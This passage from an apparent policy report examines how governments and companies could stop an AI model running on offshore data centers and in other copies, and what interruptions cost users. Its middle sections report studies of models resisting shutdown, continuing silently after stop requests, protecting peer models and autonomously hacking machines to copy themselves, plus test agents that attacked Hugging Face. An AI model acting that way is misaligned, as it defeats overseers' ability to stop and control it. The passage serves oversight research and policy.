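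Countries' powers on land reach further than the right to board because they don't depend on the data center's position or legal status. While usually only the flag state may board on the high seas, any country where the business has a supplier or customer can act against that part of the business without asking the flag state. But most of these measures leave the chips running, so they work best against the owner or the data link.

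### The seizure of REM Island

The Netherlands tested the right to board in 1964. Dutch investors had built REM Island, a platform on legs about six miles off Noordwijk, just outside Dutch waters, at a cost of 9 million guilders (offshoreradio.info, *REM-eiland*). It broadcast commercial radio and television, which Dutch broadcasters could not offer. A British trade magazine claimed that 250,000 homes regularly watched its test transmissions. offshoreradio.info's *Reflections on the REM Island Project* (2023) doubts this, because viewers needed a special aerial that was not yet available in such numbers.

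Dutch lawyers disagreed about whether the government could legally act against the television platform. Several professors thought a coastal state need not tolerate a lawless island near its shore. M.A.M. Verstegen objected that the 1958 treaty on the continental shelf gave the country rights only over natural resources, which the station wasn't extracting.

Robertson writes that the Dutch government argued that the high seas should not contain a place without law, that a country may protect its legal interests there, and that the nearest country has the best claim to do so. The resulting law, Staatsblad's *Wet installaties Noordzee* (1964), applied Dutch criminal law to installations on the Dutch part of the North Sea bed.

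It took effect on December 5. The main investor told the crew not to resist a boarding because that could jeopardize the insurance. The station voluntarily stopped its television broadcasts on December 14, and the owners announced that they had sold the business to a London company with £100 of capital and the platform to a Panamanian one. Radio broadcasts continued until December 17. That morning, according to the history website Radio London, a naval vessel and three helicopters arrived, and police landed on the platform and stopped the broadcasts.

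The station had lasted 12 days under the new law, or five days if the law dates from December 12. The offshoreradio.info history gives that later date, perhaps because of a later decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 december 1964* (1964), which applied criminal procedure to such platforms. The last-minute sale did not help, and Robertson reports that no other state protested.

Dutch viewers waited much longer for a replacement. The project led to TROS, which became a public broadcaster. Advertising on Dutch television became legal in 1967, but commercial television began only in 1989, according to *TV Noordzee*.

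The Dutch law covered only structures on the seabed, so it did not affect Radio Veronica, which broadcast from a ship off the same coast from 1960 until 1974. A floating node is more like Veronica's ship than REM Island, and a node in the middle of the Pacific has no nearby country that could use the Dutch argument. Within 200 nautical miles of its coast, a state no longer needs that argument to act against an installation, because article 60 gives it jurisdiction.

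### Britain's law against offshore radio

Britain had a larger problem, with stations on foreign-registered ships and abandoned wartime forts. A 1966 survey commissioned by Radio Caroline estimated that it and Radio London had an audience of over 8 million. Even the BBC, then Britain's only legal radio broadcaster, estimated that the offshore stations together had about a quarter of the audience of its own Light Programme, so many people would notice if they closed.

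In 1964, the government brought some forts in the Thames Estuary inside British waters by adopting new baselines across bays, as the law of the sea allowed. It could not do the same with ships farther out, and boarding them would have infringed the rights of their flag states.

European governments acted against offshore broadcasting stations by targeting their support. In January 1965, members of the Council of Europe agreed to punish anyone who helped the stations from their territory. The agreement covered equipment, repairs, supplies, transport, programs and advertising. Britain then passed the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which made it a crime to supply or staff a station, carry people or goods to it, or advertise on it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The act covered ships, fixed structures and "any other object" that was neither, so nobody could avoid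 it by disputing what counted as a ship or structure. A law on floating data centers could use the same wording.

Parliament passed the act on July 14, 1967, more than two years after the European agreement. A month later, on August 14, all but one of the stations went off the air before midnight, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Shutting down pop stations*. Britain had silenced them without anyone boarding a ship.

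Radio Caroline was the exception. It moved its office and supply base to Amsterdam and mixed fake advertisements with real ones, so prosecutors could not easily tell who was paying. In August 1974, as the Netherlands was about to apply its own ban, the ship moved to a spot about 20 miles off Britain and kept broadcasting (The Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *August 1974*). The station continued on and off until the ship sank in a storm about 12 years after the British law. Caroline shows that pressure on suppliers can fail when one nearby country leaves its ports open.

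British listeners quickly got a replacement when the BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, at the end of September 1967. The BBC did this partly in reaction to the offshore stations, and it hired some of their presenters (Ship Technology's *Pirate radio*). Robertson thinks the official broadcasters could have put the offshore stations out of business within a few weeks at any time by playing the same music. The case is therefore evidence only that a government can close a popular service when a substitute is readily available.

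A node would be easier to cut off than a radio ship in one way, because its users need its satellite connection, while anyone with a radio could hear Radio Caroline without a company's permission. It would be harder to cut off in another way, because it needs no regular deliveries and its customers could be anywhere. Caroline needed fuel, food, crew and advertisers who sold goods in Britain. A law modeled on the British one would have to name satellite service among the forbidden kinds of support.

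The 1982 convention later added the broadcasting exception in articles 109 and 110, which lets any country that can receive an illegal broadcast arrest the ship. Robertson calls this "overkill", because governments had already solved the problem on land, and he worries about weakening the flag state's exclusive authority. The same objection would apply to a new right to board ships used for dangerous computing. The objection is persuasive as long as every satellite company that could serve a node will obey a shutdown order, but governments will have a better case for boarding if one will not.

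### HavenCo and Del Complex

The closest precedent for an offshore data center is HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on Sealand, a British wartime fort about seven miles off Suffolk. The family occupying the fort had declared it independent in 1967, but no country recognized it. HavenCo offered to keep customers' servers out of reach of most governments. Before HavenCo opened, however, Britain had extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, and it considered the fort to be inside British waters.

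HavenCo went offline in 2008, after attracting only about a dozen customers, many of them online casinos, and falling out with Sealand's ruling family. Customers could use ordinary hosting companies on land instead. No law closed HavenCo, but Britain never raided it or seriously tried to stop it, so it is weak evidence that a data center can escape the law. HavenCo also depended on land for its internet connection, so Britain would have had an easy way to interfere.

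In 2023, Del Complex announced barges with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips each. TechRadar's *The first AI nation* quotes its promise that each would be a "sovereign nation state" free from regulators and useful as a tax shelter. Del Complex argued that a barge met the traditional criteria for statehood: a permanent population (the workers), a territory (the deck), a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* doubted that meeting these criteria would be enough.

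Del Complex, created by the artist Sterling Crispin, billed itself as an alternate-reality corporation and appears to have been an art project. The legal argument would fail anyway. A barge does not become a country under the law of the sea, and under article 60, artificial islands in the exclusive economic zone do not even have the status of islands. If a barge refused every existing flag, other governments would probably treat it as a stateless ship, which any warship may board.

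### A node in the South Pacific

Suppose an Oregon company owns a node registered in Panama. The node drifts 700 nautical miles from the nearest land and answers requests from users in Europe through Starlink. The US government believes the model on board is helping criminals break into hospitals.

| Who | What it could order or do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Order the owner to stop the chips and bring the node back; order SpaceX to disconnect it | Needs a suitable law, and Panama's consent to board |
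| Panama | Order a shutdown, board the node, let another country board it, or cancel its registration | Would probably need another country's ship |
| European Union and its members | Forbid the service in Europe, fine the company, and act against customers and payment firms there | Cannot board; the node could serve people elsewhere |
| Nearest coastal state | Regulate the node if it enters its economic zone, and remove it if it lingers in the territorial sea | Has no special power at 700 nautical miles |
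| Another country's warship | Check the node's nationality if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion | Has no general right to switch off a properly registered node |

To stop the data center, the United States should start with its owner. According to NOAA, the US ocean agency, American laws normally apply only within US territory unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. But an order to send a command from an office in Oregon would cover something the company does in the United States. Finding a law that authorizes the order is harder, because the AI Kill Switch Act has not passed and might not cover such a small company. If the owner refuses, the government could turn to SpaceX.

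Europe could protect its own users without American help. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and if the company ignored regulators, they could act against its European customers. None of this would require the company to stop serving people in Brazil or Japan.

The owner might also sell the node to a company in a country that refused to cooperate. REM Island's owners tried this and failed, but a genuine sale would let the node change flags legally. The United States would lose its power over the owner but not over SpaceX. If the new owner switched to a satellite company beyond American reach, the flag state would become the most important government in the case.

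Boarding would be simplest if Panama agreed before such a sale to let the crew of a US ship switch off the chips. Panama could also cancel the registration, which would leave the node stateless, as Guyana's denial left the *Skipper*. Governments disagree about how much a boarding party may do on a stateless ship beyond checking its papers. The United States would have a better claim than most as long as the owner was American.

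## Finding and stopping the same model at other sites

A coast guard crew that switches off a node in the South Pacific stops only the computers on that node. If the operator runs the same model elsewhere, users may notice a half-minute pause or nothing at all. To stop the model, an authority has to find every other copy and get someone to stop each one.

### How failover works

The operator's gateway keeps a list of the sites running each model. Every few seconds it sends each site a health check, a small test message that a working site answers at once. When a platform fails to answer several checks in a row, the gateway takes it off the list. With one check every ten seconds and a limit of three misses, removal takes about half a minute.

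The gateway then sends new requests to the remaining sites, which can answer because each has its own copy of the weights. Users lose any answer the platform was still generating, and their apps have to resend the request. The new request usually includes the earlier conversation, so the next site can continue it after a few extra seconds of processing.

Failover can happen without anyone defying an order, because the health check fails in the same way whether the coast guard has switched off the platform or a storm has sunk it.

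Customers can also set up their own failover by having their software try a second model when the first returns an error. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Chizhik (2026) told companies in *Frontier model offline by official order* that their architecture determines whether such an order causes an outage or a smooth switch. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), running sessions failed while new requests quietly fell back to a substitute.

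A customer's failover does not keep the withdrawn model running, because the substitute has different weights, but the danger may remain. Anthropic found that eight other models could do the exploit task that prompted the government's order, so a customer who switched to one of them still had that ability.

### Where copies of the weights may be

A model's weights are stored as a file of numbers, called parameters, that is easy to copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it from a drifting node over a one-gigabit-per-second satellite connection would take a little over two hours.

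| Where the copy is | Who could stop it | Could anyone confirm that it had stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own sites | The developer | Mostly, from its records, the chips' power draw and an inspection |
| Rented clouds | The developer or the cloud company | Mostly, from both companies' records and by testing the service |
| Customers' machines | The customer | Only if the customer allows an inspection |
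| Stolen copy | The thief, or police who find the machine | No, because the thief may have made more copies |
| Openly published weights | Each person who downloaded them | No |

Even a developer can lose track of copies of its own models. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set out to stop a family of research models that it had never released. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with these models was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. But on July 29, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it found and stopped another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that was still receiving a little traffic. A regulator should expect a developer's first list of copies to be incomplete.

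OpenAI also stopped derivative models, which developers make by training an existing model further. An order that named only the original model would not cover them. A search for identical files would not find them either, because changing a single number in a model changes its file's digital fingerprint.

Copies in rented clouds involve more companies but are fairly easy to stop if the developer cooperates. Anthropic has rented computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and in June it added the British company Fluidstack, according to the trade publication Capacity. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 also applied to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If a developer refused, an authority could order the cloud companies to shut off the developer's servers. The companies might not know which of those servers held the model, so they might have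 to shut off all of them.

The developer has much less control over a copy on a customer's machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates why companies want such copies. The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and stolen passwords inside the company. The developer of GLM-5.2 could not have switched off that copy, and the same would be true of an open model downloaded by a node company.

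Once a developer publishes a model's weights, shutting down every copy is practically impossible, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can change open models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect. A government could still reduce large-scale use by acting against the companies that own enough chips to serve many people. Tracking the chips would help it find those companies, but would not reveal which model they were running.

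### Tracing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The search is even harder when nobody knows which model to look for. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites a review by the AI research institute METR. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

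Hugging Face stopped them on its own systems by closing the weaknesses they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it still did not know which model was responsible. The attacker could have tricked a commercial model into helping or run an open one without safeguards.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in a test of hacking ability. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

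OpenAI connected the break-in to agents from its own tests a week after the break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Until then, OpenAI had kept running those tests. It had also missed an earlier opportunity on June 27, when staff investigated suspicious activity in the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Perez uses the incident to argue that stopping an agent system in one place may leave it active elsewhere. The argument fits the week in July, when Hugging Face had protected itself but could not protect the agents' next target.

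Government officials would face the same problem in a larger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organization, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own, so they considered it essential to identify the source quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. Their opinion is evidence of how unprepared they felt, but it doesn't indicate how likely such an attack is.

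### Models that resist shutdown

OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and they stopped when the company shut the test down. A system that acts to prevent its own shutdown would be a harder case. Many researchers expect capable agents to do this because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals, so an agent would not necessarily resist shutdown to cause one. To show that it would, one has to specify the agent's goals and how much weight each has.

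Experiments have also found that some models resist being shut down. In the best-known study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

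Clearer instructions made the models much less likely to resist shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2 percent when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

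Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, read the reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the same setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. According to Thorstad, the team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that, to shut down, they only had to keep requesting the next problem.

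The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models it planned to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more, so this result is strong evidence for DeepMind's explanation, at least in this experiment.

Thorstad gives four reasons why the study does not show that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe:

- The models were solving math problems, and continuing did no significant harm.
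- It was one study of one task.
- After clearer instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.
- DeepMind's further clarifications removed the behavior.

These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study. But knowing that an agent keeps running to finish a task rather than to survive does little to help someone stop it. Operators still need to agree on clear stop instructions before an emergency.

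Newer models do better, though not perfectly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then asked seven models to continue from that point. The requests ranged from a plain stop instruction to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator.

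Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 stayed below 0.5 percent in all three settings.

In separate runs without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 percent of the command-line tests, compared with none when it could check. The models also had no reliable way to recognize fake requests. When the researchers hid 32 fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 and Fable 5 obeyed one. An attacker can easily disable an agent that stops at any written request, but a suspicious agent may ignore its own operator.

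A signature didn't prevent every failure. In the developer sessions, about three-fifths of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said they wanted to finish their work first. One model, Kimi K3, treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. On the programming and command-line tasks, most agents that failed to stop issued another command without openly refusing, so an operator watching only for refusals would have missed them.

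If an operator sent 10,000 working agents a message to stop, a failure rate of 1.4 percent would leave about 140 still running. The operator can avoid this by cutting the agents off at the gateway and ending their programs. None of these experiments tested whether a model could defeat that kind of shutdown.

An AI system used to shut down another may also try to keep it running. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers call this "peer preservation" and suggest that models may be imitating patterns in human writing or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, a person or ordinary software should be able to carry out the shutdown without an AI system's help.

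### Whether a model can copy itself

A model that had already copied itself to another machine could survive a shutdown at the gateway. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 Palisade study by Air, Volkov and colleagues, tested whether models could make such copies. The researchers told each model to break into a vulnerable computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests.

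The open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33 percent of runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, but both copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it made a working copy in only about 7 percent of all 124.

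The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. To stop all the copies, someone would have had to disable all four machines, because each copy could run without the others.

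The conditions were much easier than in the real world. Each target had one deliberate weakness and no defenses, and the researchers provided machines that had suitable chips. They also told the models to copy themselves, so the study measured whether they could do it, not whether they would try on their own. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result more as a sign of how AI hacking tools are developing than as rogue AI breaking loose.

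But models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Models released since the study are probably better still.

The main obstacles to a leading commercial model copying itself are getting its weights, a file of perhaps a terabyte, out of a protected system unnoticed and taking over dozens of suitable chips to run them. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one such chip. Small open models can therefore copy themselves most easily, and people can already copy them without hacking. Self-copying makes these models harder to contain, but recalling every copy was already impossible.

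In the newest experiment, described in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), a tiny network passes its weights on to a new copy with small random changes. Those changes could alter what later copies do, and they would defeat a search for identical files. But the network has only 10,761 weights, and Qwen3.6-27B has about 2.5 million times as many, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large models would behave.

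### Containing a system that has spread

If nobody can find every copy, an authority can still try to cut off what the copies need to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls these needs "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centers, networks, power, factories, and robots. A system would need all five to function globally, but it could survive in one region with only some of them.

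A wave-powered node is a small example of a site that could keep running a model on its own. Shutting down an electricity grid would not stop the node, and disconnecting its satellite link would contain a dangerous model on board but leave it running.

Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralization, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. If SpaceX reconnected a node still running the model, the problem would start again. A system that resisted control might also leave inactive copies on other devices and restart from one later. Neutralizing the node would mean wiping its storage or taking the model offline for good. Investigators could keep one copy in isolated storage, as OpenAI did with its research models.

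The right response also depends on whether the system is working against its operators. For accidents, such as agents that interact too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. An adversarial system could adapt to a fixed response, so he recommends measures that authorities can escalate, from isolating particular machines to shutting down national networks and, in the worst case, power.

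The framework is untested in practice and deliberately leaves out detection. The Hugging Face case suggests this gap is serious, because OpenAI stopped the tests soon after its alert but took a week to link its agents to the attack. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

The most extreme options would affect the whole world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three of them for RAND: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue system. He estimated that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong electromagnetic pulses over a tenth of the world's land. The explosions might not damage computers inside buildings, but they would do enormous harm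 to power systems and could provoke a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably be incomplete, because the network has many independent routes. The hunting programs are speculative and could also escape control.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a situation and planning for it. He considered only an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. For a known model on a few floating platforms, an authority would have much less drastic options, starting with a call to the operator.

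## What an interruption costs the people who depend on AI

How much people lose when an AI service stops depends on what they use it for and what else they could use. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes can open a cookbook, but a hospital that replaced its night staff with an AI system may have no other way to do the work.

### Use and dependence

The number of users is a poor measure of how many people would suffer. A nurse who checks doses with a chatbot twice a month may lose something vital in a shutdown that may barely affect someone who opens one thirty times a day. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) makes the same point about students. Some build the whole framework of an essay from a model's output, and how often students use AI can't distinguish them from those who rely on it in other ways.

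A stop can cause four kinds of loss:

| What people lose | Example | How reliance builds up | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Recipes, travel plans | Habit | A search engine or another chatbot |
| Work output | Code, reports, customer service | Redesigned workflows, lost skills, fewer staff | Another model within minutes; new or retrained staff within months |
| Emotional support | Talking through a breakup | Habit and a long history with one product | Friends, family or a counselor; another chatbot, without the history |
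| Safety functions | Sorting emergency calls, running a power grid | Removal of staff and older software, shared suppliers | Manual procedures, if people still practice them |

People who would lose only convenience hardly depend on AI, because an interruption does them no serious harm. Interrupting a single product can cause all four losses, so an operator can't tell from its subscriber list who would be seriously harmed.

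### How dependence builds up

Dependence on AI usually starts with habit. Most of the software engineers surveyed for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) often thought about using language models during their work and planned to use them more. Breaking a habit is annoying, but people who have only a habit can still do the task themselves.

Workflows change next. Once a team expects AI to write every first draft, its managers set deadlines and hire on that basis. If the AI stops, the deadlines stay the same. Workers may also feel they have no choice but to use AI. A graduate student in a South Korean study said that even his professor told him to use a model to get paperwork over with.

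Skills can then fade, or never develop. An undergraduate in the same study had never done a certain coding task without ChatGPT and doubted she could.

The most serious change comes when an organization dismisses the people who used to do the work or cancels the older software, because until then it has a substitute, even if a slow one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate work to AI may still keep the power to decide and the option to replace the system. Keeping that option costs money every month and brings no visible benefit until something fails, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop it.

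Finally, a substitute may rely on the same supplier as the product it replaces. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, had problems on September 3, 2026, because Claude and Grok were failing, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A programmer who kept Cursor as a backup for Claude could have lost both that morning.

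### Outages lasting minutes or hours

Short interruptions have become common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that major AI platforms had 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, based these figures on complaints from US users, so some of the increase may come from people noticing outages more rather than from longer or more frequent failures.

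The September 3 outage was the closest thing yet to every provider stopping at once. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed that morning, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the details. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about 34 minutes, and a second period of errors followed. Claude's errors ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

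SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause. Google's Gemini had only limited trouble, so many people could still switch to a leading chatbot.

Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT that day, fewer than one for every 3,000 of its weekly users. That number doesn't measure the harm, because most people who lose a chatbot for half an hour wait and try again, and someone with a real emergency is unlikely to stop and file a report.

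Stock trading provides a better measure because exchanges record every trade. Researchers at Singapore Management University studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. During the outages, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 percent. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar drop of 5.6 percent in trading by individual investors.

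These studies show that some investors were already using ChatGPT to trade a few months after its release. They don't show that the outages did much damage, since an investor can usually trade later and the exchange kept working. An outage that stopped banks from making payments would be far more serious, but neither study covers one.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted long enough for researchers to measure its effect on finished work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used the model during its three days on the market and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The comparison covered pull requests on the website GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to software, which somebody then merges into the project or rejects.

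Most of the developers switched models. Fable 5's share of their pull requests fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent, and Opus 4.8 took over about three-quarters. Opus 4.8 scores almost 11 points lower on a standard coding test, but the switch made little difference to the developers' work. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. They also opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before the release.

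The measure might miss a decline in code quality entirely, because developers had merged 95 percent of a sample of about 2,000 pull requests themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval. A better model also had little room to raise the rate, since more than nine in ten were merged within a week even before Fable 5 came out.

Still, only 27 percent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 after it returned, so many of these developers evidently didn't miss it much. The study is good evidence that programmers lose little when one model becomes unavailable but a slightly weaker one remains. It can't show how much they would lose if they had no model at all, or if they had spent a year building their work around the missing one.

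### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 came closer to a total stop, because there were few good substitutes then. The country's privacy regulator objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and Italians had no official access for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in other countries before and after the ban began. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, overall activity didn't change measurably, but they were briefly less likely to publish releases, which are finished versions of a program for others to use.

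Users in Italy may have recovered partly by evading the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found increased use of tools that get around internet blocks, such as the Tor network, which hides a user's location. Those tools worked because OpenAI was still serving users outside Italy, so they would not help if the service itself were shut down.

Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found a longer-lasting drop in productivity among people new to GitHub. It fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky found nearly the opposite, with losses mainly among older accounts and those with few followers. The studies measured different kinds of output, and it is unclear whether beginners or experienced users would suffer more.

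Researchers who compared the stock market value of Italian firms in different industries concluded that the ban had also hurt productivity and changed investors' behavior, according to WashU (2023). But ChatGPT was only a few months old then, so hardly any company could have already dismissed staff because of the tool. A ban of the same length in 2026 would probably cost companies more.

### Working without any model

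The best description of office work without AI comes from a South Korean experiment. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users to give up language models for four working days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people, six of them students, completed the study.

The participants managed without AI, but their work suffered. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and one stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. Several hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

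Ten volunteers can't represent hundreds of millions of users, and Oh and colleagues chose them because they relied heavily on AI. The volunteers also knew the models would be back in four days, which made it easy to postpone tasks. The undergraduate with the coding task said she would not have taken part if one had been due that week. If a shutdown had no known end date, people would have to do such tasks without help or miss their deadlines.

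Larger experiments have become difficult because developers don't want to be in the group without AI. METR (2026) began a new trial of coding tools in August 2025 and concluded by February that its results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. These refusals probably made the measured benefit of AI too small, since the developers who gain most from it have the most reason to refuse.

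However, even a strong preference for AI is a poor guide to how much people would lose without it. METR's earlier trial found that AI tools from the first half of 2025, now long out of date, made experienced developers about 20 percent slower.

Even large gains on single tasks may shrink before they reach a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI sped up coding much more than it increased the amount of software people released and used, because other steps still depended on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10 percent more expensive relative to labor, companies would raise their ratio of labor to AI by only about 2.5 percent.

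That low figure means that a shutdown would reduce a software company's output by less than you would expect from the speed of its AI, because AI was never the only bottleneck. It also means that a company that had reorganized around AI could not easily make up for the loss by having its remaining staff work harder.

### Whether doctors lose their skills

Medicine has the best evidence on fading skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

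The centers in this study switched AI on for some days and off for others, although news reports often give the impression that the doctors had lost it for good. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. If the whole drop came from exposure to AI, then in about six of every hundred later patients, doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

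But part of the drop may have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients, which could have affected the result because the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups. The doctors may also have concentrated less on days without AI because they knew it would be back. That would be a change in behavior rather than a lost skill, and it might disappear if the AI never came back.

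A Norwegian trial did remove the AI, and it found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

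| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. The Norwegian trial is better evidence about a permanent withdrawal because the AI had actually been removed. But the trial is small. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the removal, and the results don't rule out a modest decline.

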